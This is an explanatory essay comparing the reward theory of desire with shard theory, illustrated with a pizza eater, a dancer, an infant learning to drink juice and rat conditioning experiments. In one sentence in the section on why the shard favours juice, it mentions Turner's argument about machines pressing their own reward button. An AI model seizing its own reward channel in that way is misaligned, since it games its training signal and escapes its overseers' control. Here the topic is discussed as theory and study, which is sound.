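# Reward, Desire and Shard Theory: What Reinforcement Installs in a Learner

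## Reward, learning and desire

Reinforcement is the process by which the consequences of an action make that action more or less likely in future. Psychologists first studied it in animals. Computer scientists later based a family of algorithms on it, called reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The effect of reinforcement on motivation is less clear. A child who gets a smile for sharing a toy will probably share again, but the smile may have left her with a habit, an expectation of more smiles, or a real wish for her friend to have the toy.

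Two accounts of what a learner wants centre on reinforcement. The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly developed the reward theory of desire, which holds that wanting something for its own sake means being organized so that representing it helps produce a learning signal. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which holds that rewards shape a learner's internal computations into many separate influences on its decisions, each active only in certain situations, and do not generally make the learner want reward. The cases that test these accounts include a dancer picking up a step, an infant drinking juice, a maze-solving network, and language models that have information about the rewards in their training.

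### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning starts from the problem of how an agent can improve its behaviour by interacting with its environment. Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, *Reinforcement learning*, gives the examples of a baby plover learning to survive by hopping around and a newcomer learning her way around London with a map and some trial and error. The agent is whatever makes the decisions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will, which may include parts of its own body.

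Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), describes a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. In this situation, the person is hungry, the friends are there and the shop is close. The actions are walking in, paying, lifting a slice and biting. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and the reward leads to an update, a change in the person that makes the decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. The part of a learner that turns situations into actions is its *policy*, which engineers also call the actor. The update slightly changes the person's policy, so they may go in when they walk past the pizza shop next week.

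Between leaving work and taking the first bite, the person had dozens of thoughts and made dozens of movements, only some of which helped cause the bite. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which of these internal computations the reward strengthens or weakens. Turner's candidates include the thought that an evening with friends will be fun, the knowledge that the shop is nearby, the routine for taking out a wallet at a till, and the rule of biting when the slice is near the mouth and the mouth is empty. Credit assignment is harder when the reward is delayed, as in chess, where a player may gain the decisive advantage thirty moves before the win. Turner also warns that these English descriptions are a convenience, since the changes training makes in a network may not correspond neatly to human concepts.

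Many learners also have a *value function*, or critic, which is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. Haas describes the expected value of a situation as the discounted sum of future reward that the agent can expect from it, given its policy. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at the next steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the value is the expected total of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

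Suppose the first bite brings a reward of 10, nothing else brings any, and γ is 0.9. The value is 10 when the slice is at the mouth and the bite is the next step. It is 9 one step earlier, at the counter, and 8.1 at the door, even though neither place brings any reward itself. For a person whose policy is always to walk past, the value at the door is 0. Haas makes a similar point with coffee. Drinking it may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected value for someone whose next steps lead to a cup.

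Many algorithms update on the gap between the reward received and the reward expected, one common form of *learning signal*. If the person expected 7 from the bite and got 10, the signal is +3. A soggy slice that brings 4 gives −3, and a slice as good as expected gives 0 and produces no update. Some algorithms correct an estimate before any outcome arrives. Haas borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, in which a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain for Saturday on Monday and a 60% chance on Tuesday. The forecaster can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for the weekend.

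### Prize, event and number

In everyday English a reward is a pleasant thing that somebody has earned, such as pizza on Friday after a hard week. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the ordinary word applies only where there is some notion of desert, or of conscious work towards a goal. Experimental psychologists use the word for a cause of reinforcement. According to the review, the Oxford English Dictionary has no example of this sense older than twentieth-century behaviourism. Reward in this sense is usually an object or an event, such as the taste of the pizza or a drop of juice on a monkey's tongue. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) use the word more broadly, for the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state.

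In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number that the algorithm uses in the update. The *reward function* is whatever computes that number from what happened, such as a program that checks the score of a game, a person who rates an answer, or a circuit in the brain. In this usage, the bite is a rewarding event, and the reward is the 10 that follows from it. The reward can also occur without the event, since a drug or an electrode that acts on the brain's reward circuitry can produce the signal without a meal.

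A reward does not have to be pleasant, or even noticed. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder separated reward from pleasure partly because pleasure is always conscious, while reinforcement often is not. Turner thinks the pleasant connotations of "reward" mislead people about what trained systems will want, and he suggests reading the word as "cognition-updater" instead. He doubts that pleasure and the brain's learning signals are the same thing, but he does not claim to know how they are related.

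A designer decides what earns a machine reward, but nobody decides this for an animal. Haas reports a puzzle about this that Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as ordinary sensations, with no reward value attached, so the animal itself must assign one. Evolution may have provided mechanisms that turn certain sensations into reward, above all those of food and water. People may also get reward from getting closer to goals they set themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school. Haas does not say how sensations are converted into reward, and assumes only that minds like ours do it somehow, below the level of the whole person. If the goals people set themselves do feed into the reward function, then goals influence reward as well as being influenced by it, which makes it more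 pressing to say what a desire is.

### Kinds of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for it if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of it, find her mind returning to it, and judge that tea would be a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects belong to the nature of desire and which merely accompany it. Schroeder's survey article *Desire* (2006) describes three main answers: that desires essentially lead to action, that pleasure is their essence, and that they essentially open a creature to reward-based learning.

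P conventionally stands for what someone desires, and most theorists take P to be a state of affairs. When Nora wants a cup of tea, P is that she drinks one in the near future. Stating P this precisely means choosing between similar states of affairs. Nora would not be satisfied by owning a cup of tea she never drank, or by drinking one next year. The same choice arises for animals and programs, whose behaviour may fit several candidates for P equally well.

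An *intrinsic desire* is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. A father's desire for his child to do well is intrinsic if he wants it for the child's sake, even if he also wants it because worry would keep him awake. A desire is usually called instrumental if its object matters only as a means to something else. Schroeder's 2004 book classes even the desire for food as instrumental, because it varies with appetite. On his view, it serves unconscious intrinsic desires to keep blood sugar, salt and the like near their set points. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought this a stretch for a hungry child reaching for a roll, and it is hard to disagree if "wants" is to keep its ordinary meaning.

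Philosophers also distinguish desires by whether they are active. Ben, another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them. He has this desire even while he sleeps, but for most of that time it doesn't affect what he thinks or does, so it is a *standing desire*. When he passes a sports shop and slows down to look, the desire has become *occurrent*, meaning that it is affecting him at that moment. People don't always act on their occurrent desires. Someone who makes breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to be back in it. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real and treat standing desires as mere dispositions to produce them. The reward theory instead takes standing intrinsic desires as its primary subject.

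### Realizers

A *realizer* is the physical or computational part whose state makes it true that a system has a given desire. In a simpler case, when a phone has an alarm set for seven, some pattern of charge in its memory makes that true and so realizes the setting. The owner's finger caused the setting and the noise at seven is its effect, but neither is the setting.

In a brain, telling a realizer from a cause can take a long scientific argument. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that episodes of pleasure are identical to the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, by the brain's reward system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder concluded that the same system's output realizes a form of unconscious learning and causes pleasure. Both used a method that Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, calls natural kindism. A natural kindist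 starts with the causal role that people associate with a mental term, looks for whatever in the brain plays that role, and identifies the mental state with it if it forms a single scientific kind. "Identifies" is meant loosely, since a natural kindist may hold either that a desire is its neural realizer or that the two are distinct and the realizer makes the desire present.

Arpaly and Schroeder use a confusingly similar phrase, *realizer desire*, to mean a desire for something that would count as an instance of what one intrinsically desires. Suppose a drunken reveller wakes someone who intrinsically wants to be civil and tolerant, and who therefore wants not to yell at him. Keeping quiet is itself civil, rather than a means to later civility, so the desire to keep quiet is a realizer desire. Like every desire on this view, it also has a realizer somewhere in the person's brain. As Pober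 notes, Arpaly and Schroeder regard instrumental and realizer desires as mere manifestations of intrinsic desires combined with beliefs, and their theory is about the intrinsic ones.

### Two accounts and three questions

Schroeder set out the reward theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) to explain what desires are, and Arpaly and Schroeder built a moral psychology on it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to desire P intrinsically is to constitute P as a reward. The "reward" here is P itself, the thing represented, not the number in an algorithm. A push to act and a feeling of pleasure commonly accompany desire, but on their account neither is essential to it (*Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, review of *In Praise of Desire*).

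Pope and Turner published "The shard theory of human values" on the AI Alignment Forum in September 2022 to explain how values form. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarized the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. The summary describes shards as influences on decision-making, formed by reinforcement events and activated by particular contexts. For example, a friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that led a person to meet them, and when the friend is present later, the person is inclined to spend time with them again.

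Both accounts could be true, since someone may accept that rewards build shards and still wonder whether any given shard is a desire. The accounts differ when applied to a particular learner, and there it helps to separate three questions.

After some months, the pizza eater turns in at the shop without much thought. The rewards may have left a motor habit, a better estimate of how good the pizza is, or a pull towards friends that the shop's sign triggers. They may also have left an interest in reward itself. Turner's behavioural criterion for this is that a "reward optimizer" not only gets a lot of reward but reliably chooses reward without the pizza over the pizza without reward. This criterion defines *reward-seeking*, and a learner can meet it even if nothing inside it explicitly represents reward.

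Whether training has installed a desire depends on the theory of desire as well as on the learner. On a standard action-based theory, a person desires pizza if they are disposed to do whatever they believe will get them pizza. On the reward theory, desiring pizza depends on whether representing it contributes to a learning signal, so a creature that could neither move nor feel might in principle have desires. Training can also leave a person's desires unchanged, as when someone who always wanted pizza learns only the way to the shop.

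If a learner has a desire, any of the parts already described could realize it: the reward function (or the brain circuit that plays its role), the value function, or the policy. In humans, all of these are inside the head, but an artificial learner's reward function is often outside the trained network, as a separate program or a person who rates its behavior. Whether such a learner has a desire may therefore depend on whether the reward function counts as part of the learner.

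## The reward theory of desire and a dancer learning a step

People are the easiest case for the reward theory because the circuit that produces reward in a person is clearly part of the learner. Pober quotes an example from Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire*. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, sees his more experienced partner approaching and takes a matching step backward. His partner smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds by releasing a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to step back the next time a partner moves towards him. The smile, the smooth dancing, or whatever these signify to him has then acted as a reward.

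Arpaly and Schroeder count anything as a reward if it triggers this sort of learning, the sort people describe when they say someone has learned to speak more in class.

### From the signal to the desire

If representing the smile helped to produce the signal, Juan in some sense wanted his partner to smile. But few people want someone's mouth to take a certain shape for its own sake. Pober takes this to be a realizer desire, meaning that Juan intrinsically wants something the smile signifies, such as his partner's approval, and the smile counts as an instance of it.

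A single burst of activity is weak evidence for all this, because the smile arrived together with the smooth dancing and either could have produced the signal. It would help to know how Juan's brain responds when a partner smiles after he stumbles, or doesn't smile after a perfect step. If the response disappears once he realizes that his partner was smiling at a friend across the room, approval is a better candidate than smiles for what he intrinsically desires. And if he cares about approval only because it leads to more invitations to dance, his intrinsic desire is for something else. On the reward theory, there is a fact about what he intrinsically desires, and it depends on which representations contribute to the signal.

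Juan's desire for approval must also have existed before he took the step, or the smile could not have worked as a reward. The smile changed his policy by strengthening his tendency to step back when a partner approaches. So the example shows a desire contributing to learning, but doesn't explain how Juan came to have it.

### A lasting organization

Arpaly and Schroeder speak of constituting P as a reward. Schroeder's 2004 book describes a desire more mechanically, as "a representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal". The blogger Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005) quotes this wording in *Is "desire" a natural kind term?*, a post attacking Schroeder's view. In Juan's case, the capacity is his ability to represent approval, whether he sees it in a face or hears it in a remark. The mention of punishment covers aversions. If Juan dreads treading on his partner's foot,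 representations of doing so feed into a parallel system that produces punishment signals.

Juan's desire for approval is the organization of his reward system, not the burst that follows the smile. The burst lasts a moment, while Juan wants approval even when he is asleep. Pober compares the organization to a light bulb with a switch. Representing the smile flips the switch, the learning signal is the light, and the desire is the bulb, which is there whether or not it is lit. The organization is how the parts of the system connect, and it explains why Juan tends to respond to approval as he does.

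Some arithmetic gives another reason to distinguish the desire from the burst. Suppose approval is worth 4 to Juan, and he is a nervous beginner who expects only 1 from his next step. The smile produces a signal of +3. A year later he dances well, expects the full 4 and gets it, so the signal is 0. If the desire were the burst, Juan would have stopped wanting approval once he was sure of getting it. On the reward theory, the smile still contributes 4, but his expectation cancels it. The desire shows up in the signal again when a partner he expected to please gives him nothing, and the signal falls to −4.

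### What the word "desire" refers to

People understand the word "desire" without having heard of learning signals, so Arpaly and Schroeder need a reason to define desire in terms of them. Their reason is natural kindism, the method of identifying a mental state with whatever in the brain plays its familiar role. For them, a *natural kind* is a kind that scientists find useful for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena. In their version of the method, they use the familiar effects of desire only to find the kind, not to define it, so a desire could in principle exist without any of those effects.

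The method can fail when one word covers more than one kind of thing. People once took jade to be a single kind of stone, but mineralogists found that it was two different minerals. Pober describes a similar argument about emotion by the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who held that anger and other basic emotions have a very different neural basis from the higher emotions. Griffiths concluded that "emotion" names at least two kinds and that scientists should stop using it as a name for one. If separate systems turned out to produce the effects of desire, the same reasoning would count against treating desire as one kind.

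Schroeder thinks that desire passes this test. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, he describes a single neural structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, as the common cause of the action, the pleasure and some of the thought and attention that people associate with desire. He concludes that desires are mechanisms of reward-based learning, a view he developed from Fred Dretske's proposal that desires determine which states of affairs drive such learning. In *Review of In Praise of Desire*, Koi calls the evidence that the reward system plays all these roles robust but not conclusive.

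According to Pober, Schroeder identifies the reward system with a circuit that includes the ventral tegmental area, the substantia nigra and the basal ganglia. The first two lie in the midbrain, and the dopamine-releasing cells of the substantia nigra are in a region called the pars compacta. On Schroeder's account, the basal ganglia help both to compute reward and to produce movement. The circuit also has outputs to the motor cortex and other regions that initiate action, which would explain how one system can drive learning and move the body. Neuroscientists dispute whether these structures compute reward. But Pober defines the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the computation between them, so the anatomy is only where the system is found in humans and other mammals.

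### Action, pleasure and reward

Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) takes its title from motivation, pleasure and reward, each of which suggests a theory of what desire is. Most philosophers since Hume have chosen motivation, but Lauria and Deonna (2017) complain in *The Nature of Desire* that philosophers have rarely defended this choice in detail. They list it as a dogma, along with the idea that the reward system is the key to desire.

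If a desire were just a disposition to bring something about, a woman with a tendency to stutter would desire to stutter. The standard action-based theory avoids this by bringing in the person's beliefs about what their actions will achieve. Dennis Stampe replies with the case of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. Nerves then dispose him to serve in exactly that way, though he badly wants to avoid a double fault. Warren Quinn's man who turns on radios for no reason raises a similar problem. Some action theorists answer that a desire must have the function of producing action, and that a nervous belief does not have the function of making itself come true. This answers the tennis player case, but not the objection from philosophers who think that a judgment that something is good can also have the function of moving people, without being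 a desire.

Schroeder also argues that the action theory leaves out some desires. A person might want pi to be a rational number, want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour whatever they do. Action theorists can call these attitudes wishes and reserve "desire" for the rest. This answer is least convincing for the committee case, since the applicant's attitude differs from ordinary wanting only in that it leaves them nothing to do. On the reward theory, the applicant desires the favourable decision if representing it would contribute to a positive learning signal.

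The strength of desires raises a further difficulty. Someone who wants a child called Cecilia to do well may be readier to help her when they are cheerful and wide awake than when they are sad or sleepy. It would be odd to conclude that their desire is weaker at those times. If action is only an effect of desire, the desire can stay the same while mood and tiredness change how effectively it produces action. Feelings can also vary while the desire stays the same. The thought of a dog biting Cecilia may be much more upsetting than the thought of her catching chickenpox, even to someone who thinks both would harm her about equally.

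On a pleasure-based theory, to desire that P is to be disposed to feel pleasure when P seems true and displeasure when it seems false. Galen Strawson supports this theory by arguing that a creature that could feel pleasure and displeasure but could not act would still seem to want the things that pleased it. Schroeder objects that pleasure normally results from desires being better satisfied, and perhaps represents that change. If Juan feels pleasure at the smile because he is getting what he wants, his desire must be something other than the pleasure.

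Evidence from the brain also bears on Carolyn Morillo's view that pleasure is the reward system's release of dopamine. The system's activity coincides with pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes causes pleasure. Both facts fit her view, but they are just as likely if the system is one normal cause of pleasure rather than pleasure itself. Schroeder's encyclopedia entry cites findings that fit the causal explanation better: some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes.

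These arguments do not rule out the view that desire has no single essence. On a holistic theory, a creature desires P if it has enough of the usual features, such as acting to get P, enjoying P and attending to reasons for it. Schroeder concedes in his entry that a holistic theory can also allow one effect of a desire to vary while the desire's strength stays the same. The case for preferring the reward theory therefore rests mainly on the claim that a single natural kind underlies all these features.

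### Objections

Schroeder himself says that learning-based theories have the least initial plausibility of those he surveys. On these theories, a creature that could represent the weather and learn in the right way could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being moved to do anything about either. Michael Bratman makes a version of this objection, as do Andrew Brook and Noa Latham in a 2006 symposium on Schroeder's book in the journal Dialogue. According to Koi, Arpaly and Schroeder concede that an unconscious response of this kind hardly seems to be an intrinsic desire, but they reply that people sometimes discover surprising facts about familiar things.

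That reply is good if people use "desire" as they use "water", for something whose nature they are willing to learn from science. But they might use it as they use "chair", for anything with roughly the right features. In that case neuroscience could discover what causes desires in humans without discovering what desires are. Many people are reluctant to say that the motionless, unfeeling creature wants anything, which is some evidence for the second use.

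Schroeder distinguishes desire from pleasure because pleasure is an effect of desire, but a summary of *In Praise of Desire* lists learning among the effects of intrinsic desires too, along with attention and feelings. The theory therefore has to explain why learning reveals the nature of desire when the other effects don't. The best answer available to Arpaly and Schroeder is that a system could be a reward system without causing pleasure, but not if it could never contribute to a learning signal.

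The reviewer of Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found a different weakness, in another argument about reward. According to that argument, rewarding people, in the ordinary sense, means giving them something they desire, so reinforcement learning theory, which explains what reward is, should also explain what desire is. The reviewer objected that the argument uses "reward" in two senses. The theory describes reward in the psychologists' sense, while ordinary rewards change behaviour by leading people to expect more of them. The objection is sound, but it has less force against the argument from common causes, which never uses the ordinary notion of reward.

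Pober challenges the theory with two examples. Marge has never tasted frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. Homer buys a Milky Way, a chocolate bar he loved as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge's brain produces a positive learning signal and Homer's a negative one. The reward theory therefore seems to imply that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood, which is the opposite of what most people would say.

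Pober himself suggests how the theory could answer these cases. Marge may have had an intrinsic desire for things that taste like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do. Homer may have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would still provide it. People can be wrong about what their desires are for, and Schroeder expects his theory to reveal desires that nobody suspected. But a defender could explain away any surprise by widening the content of the desire. An independent test would help guard against this, such as checking whether other foods that taste like chicken also reward Marge. Pober accepts that the cases do not refute the theory, but he revises it in response, tying desire to the reward a creature expects.

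### How a new intrinsic desire forms

Instrumental and realizer desires are easy to explain. Someone who wants approval and comes to believe that good dancing earns it will want to dance well. Intrinsic desires are harder to explain because, by definition, they do not depend on a further desire in this way. Some may be innate, and Schroeder's encyclopedia entry suggests desires for pleasure, gentle touch, food and water as candidates. Others must be acquired, such as a fan's desire for the Columbus Blue Jackets to win at ice hockey.

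Michael Smith proposes that reasoning can create intrinsic desires. If someone believes they would want to give money to the world's poor if they were rational, that belief tends to make them want to give it. But it is hard to tell whether the new desire is intrinsic or just a realizer of an older desire to do what is rational.

Schroeder himself proposes that we acquire new intrinsic desires when a new state of affairs is paired with one that already satisfies an intrinsic desire. His example is a young child who intrinsically wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. The mother's presence often comes shortly before both, and a child who notices the connection will want her there as a means to them. Even if the child doesn't notice, each satisfaction of the older desires produces learning that tends to give the child an intrinsic desire for the mother's presence. Pober also allows that a learner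 can come to intrinsically desire a cue that predicts reward, and refers readers to Peter Railton's essay in *The Nature of Desire* for an account of how this happens.

Psychologists study the same process in animals as *conditioned reinforcement*, in which a stimulus that meant nothing at first comes to work as a reward. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, uses a standard rule for how the value of such a stimulus grows:

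V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V is the value of the stimulus on a given trial, R is the value of the innate reward that follows it, and α is a learning rate. Suppose a feed is worth 10 to the child, the mother's arrival is initially worth 0, and α is 0.5. After one pairing her arrival is worth 5, after two 7.5, and after three 8.75. The value levels off as it approaches 10.

This calculation does not settle whether the child wants the mother for her own sake or as a sign of milk. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005) that separates these possibilities in rats. The rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so the sugar lost its appeal. They then gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. If the rats had valued the cue only as a route to sugar,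 they should not have pressed the lever, but they did. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

This conclusion does not quite follow on the reward theory. A cue can produce a learning signal just by raising the animal's expectations, without counting as received reward. The rats may have kept an outdated prediction, a stored value for the cue that the sickness never corrected. Arpaly and Schroeder tie intrinsic desire to received reward, so an outdated prediction would not count as an intrinsic desire. Rigoli considers a similar objection, that stored values by definition cannot belong to the reward function. He replies that anyone who thinks a reward function can be learned should accept that stored values can be part of it. But he uses "reward function" for the numbers a brain attaches to outcomes when it plans, such as 10 for a chocolate bar and 0 for the fridge it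 is in. An outcome could become an end for planning without becoming a reward that drives learning.

A leftover prediction should fade over time as the cue keeps appearing without sugar, while a real reward should keep its power. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually stop motivating choice when animals keep meeting them without any innate reward, which favours the prediction account. The evidence that the cue becomes a real reward is less direct. In classical conditioning, a response that has died out can return in a new place or after some time, so the value may persist even when it no longer shows in behaviour, but nobody has established whether this holds for conditioned reinforcers. Rigoli also points out that people largely keep the ethical values they acquire when young, although this does not show how they acquired them.

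Values may also depend less on their source with each step away from it. In an experiment by Rescorla (1980), animals learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Researchers have not tested whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its appeal.

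So the same smiles that strengthen Juan's backward step from the first evening may also, over months, make smooth dancing a reward in its own right, because it so often comes just before approval. Having Juan dance with someone whose opinion he does not care about would be the equivalent of making the rats' sugar unappealing. If a well-matched step still produced a learning signal after many such dances, he would have acquired an intrinsic desire to dance well. On the reward theory, then, reinforcement can install desires only when it changes what counts as a reward, and a great deal of learning does not change that.

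Association may not be the only way people acquire new ends. In Albert Bandura's experiments of 1961, children watched an adult attack a doll without getting any reward for it, and were later more likely to attack the doll themselves. Rigoli suggests that people sometimes adopt an end just by seeing someone else pursue it. A study of goal contagion gives this idea little support, because reading about a person trying to earn money made participants pursue money more only if they were already interested in it. Rigoli also tentatively suggests that people can acquire abstract ends by generalizing. Someone who has come to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to parents might come to value tradition itself.

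Koi worries that such an account leaves out whether a desire is authentically a person's own. People learn to want new things in response to their surroundings, including the meagre options those may offer, and the reward system treats a desire acquired this way like any other. Most people would still distinguish authentic desires from inauthentic ones and think the difference important to moral agency. Koi suggests that Arpaly and Schroeder could deny that the distinction matters, or say that it depends on facts other than what desires are. The second answer seems better, because knowing that Juan really wants approval does not settle whether it was good for him to learn to want it.

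## The shard account and an infant learning to drink juice

Juan already wanted approval when he first stepped back to match his partner, so his case shows reward acting on someone who has desires. Pope and Turner's main example begins with a baby who has never tasted juice. They speculate about how one simple value might form, in enough detail to show where, on their account, the value first appears.

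### From a sip to a plan

The shard account begins with a circuit, specified by the genome, that receives signals about what is on the tongue and what the body needs. It produces a reward when the baby tastes sugar while hungry. Human newborns respond to sweetness with characteristic tongue movements, so some reaction to it is innate. Pope and Turner suppose that this reaction includes a reward of this simple kind.

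The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and takes a sip. The circuit produces a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the sip. After some repetition, her arm moves by reflex towards a juice pouch when one is in the middle of her view. She has no model of the room yet, so a pouch behind her doesn't affect what she does.

Her brain gradually builds a rough model of her surroundings, including things she can't see. Suppose the model includes juice behind her, and she happens to turn round. Seeing the pouch triggers her old reflex, and she drinks. Because turning led to the drink, credit assignment strengthens turning too, and she becomes more likely to turn whenever her model includes juice behind her. Psychologists call this way of building complicated behaviour out of simpler behaviour *shaping*.

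Pope and Turner call the resulting collection of computations the juice shard. The computations form one shard because similar rewards, all from drinking juice, produced them. The original reflex is one component, or *subshard*. Other rewards produce other shards at the same time.

The last step is planning. The baby can already predict what she will see if she moves in a certain way. Acting on these predictions gets her more juice, so reinforcement favours using them, and a crude planner develops. The planner has to settle conflicts between shards. A hungry baby who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice will get neither for a while, and the delay tends to weaken this dithering.

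Pope and Turner call a shard's influence on the planner *bidding*. When the juice shard is active, it makes the planner more likely to choose plans that lead to juice and may count against plans that don't. They give no formula for combining bids. But suppose bids add up, the juice shard gives 3 to any plan that includes juice, and another shard gives 2 to any plan that includes a cuddle. For the infant, crawling left to the juice then scores 3, crawling right to her father for a cuddle scores 2, and fetching the juice and taking it to her father for a cuddle scores 5.

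The auction is a metaphor. Pope and Turner think shards share one model of the world and are not little people with plans of their own. They estimate that most shards pursue goals only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

### Why the shard favours juice

Pope and Turner think the baby will come to favour juice rather than whatever activates her sugar circuit, even though that circuit produced every one of these rewards. Their reason is that credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the drink, which included recognizing the pouch, representing the juice behind her and turning round. None of these had the form "if this will activate the sugar circuit, do it", so there was no such rule to strengthen.

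The difference matters when reward is available without juice, as it would be if the baby grew up still liking juice and could have a wire in her brain stimulate the sugar circuit directly. If she could predict the results accurately, she would foresee drinking less juice afterwards, so her juice shard would count against using the wire. Turner makes a similar argument about machines that could press their own reward button.

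The argument depends on which concepts a learner has when the rewards arrive. If someone already thinks about pleasant feelings and chooses a drink in order to feel good, reward could strengthen that way of choosing. Pope and Turner accept that such "hedonic" shards can form and think they partly explain why people seem to value rewarding experiences for their own sake. They add that even self-proclaimed hedonists care substantially about things in the world. Their argument therefore shows that reward need not become a learner's goal, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

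The goal may not be juice. If every rewarding drink came from a pouch, tasted sweet and relieved hunger, the strengthened computations might track any of these features. Offering the baby juice in a cup and water in a pouch would help to distinguish these possibilities. Pope and Turner's label is reasonable for an older child who recognizes juice in any container, but less so for a baby whose reflex responds to the look of a pouch.

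### Assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out with mostly random local connections, although genes may determine its large-scale layout. The second is that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next input and correcting its errors (self-supervised learning), which is how the baby gets her model of the room. The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning, with rewards from inherited circuits in the brainstem and midbrain. Pope and Turner take no position on the exact algorithm.

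If the cortex starts out like this, a concept such as death has no fixed location that genes could specify. Pope and Turner infer that the genome can't directly wire a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes a person afraid. It can much more easily connect reward to sugar on the tongue, because the taste buds are in a predictable place. They therefore think people learn most of their values, starting from fairly simple rewards.

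Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making. The context is mental and consists of the signals that reach a circuit, so juice behind the baby affects her decisions only once her brain represents it. The definition is broad enough to include a weakness for doughnuts, though they prefer to call that a "doughnut shard" because most people wouldn't list doughnuts among their values.

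A person can also have a value in this sense and want to be rid of it, as many people with a fear of spiders do. Philosophers more often use "value" for how good something is, and someone can judge a thing good without being moved to pursue it. Pope and Turner's definition is closer to desire, but broader than most theories of desire allow. It includes a habit of turning left outside the front door, because the habit influences decisions in a particular context whether or not the person wants to go left.

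### Nearby strangers and tall sunflowers

Pope and Turner use their theory to explain why people help strangers nearby more readily than strangers far away. They borrow the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in front of someone who would ruin their shoes in a rescue. Most people would probably save the child, but few donate the price of the shoes to save a child in another country.

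Pope and Turner's explanation is that people get most of their rewards for helping children face to face. Perhaps an inherited circuit produces a reward at the sight of a smile. An adult who helps a lost child find her parents sees her smile, and credit assignment strengthens the concern that led him to help. This concern is later most active in similar situations, so seeing a child who needs help activates it more strongly than knowing that a child is suffering somewhere. Pope and Turner also suggest that, because people's past rewards came from helping one child at a time, the amount they will pay to help doesn't rise in proportion to the number of children at risk.

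The explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from its rivals. An adult can understand that a drowning child is in danger without ever having been rewarded for helping one, and may be more confident that wading in will work than that a donation will. A better test would compare people with different histories. If Pope and Turner are right, people who have often found it rewarding to help at a distance, such as by exchanging letters with a child they sponsor, should favour nearby strangers less than other people do.

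Pope and Turner try to show that their theory also rules things out. They imagine someone claiming that people reliably become timid among tall sunflowers and are then easier to sell things to. Most people's experiences with sunflowers are pleasant and have given them no reason to become timid, so the theory predicts no such effect. But hardly anyone would expect the effect even without the theory. One can also fairly easily invent a history that would produce it, such as one in which sunflowers remind people of quiet places where they have learned to be meek.

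A more useful prediction would be of a surprising effect in a learner whose history researchers had already measured. Defenders of the theory say the best way to falsify it is to disprove one of its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. They also concede that different learning histories can produce a wide variety of values, so the theory rules out few values in general. Pope and Turner mention an experiment on pigeons that seems to conflict with their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it.

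### Genes and values

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. His main evidence is *heritability*, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences. He cites a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. The traits included physical ones, but Miller also cites research that puts the heritability of political values at about 40%.

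Miller adds that if genes only set up crude rewards at birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up. But for many behavioural traits it rises. The heritability of intelligence, for instance, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

Pope replied that he had expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Inherited differences in reward circuits could produce much of that variation. Suppose one baby's sugar circuit produces a reward of 10 for a sip of juice and another's produces 4. After the same number of sips, the first baby will probably have the stronger juice shard. The difference between them is heritable even though both learned to like juice. Reward circuits also operate throughout life, so their effects can build up. Some inherited drives also change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

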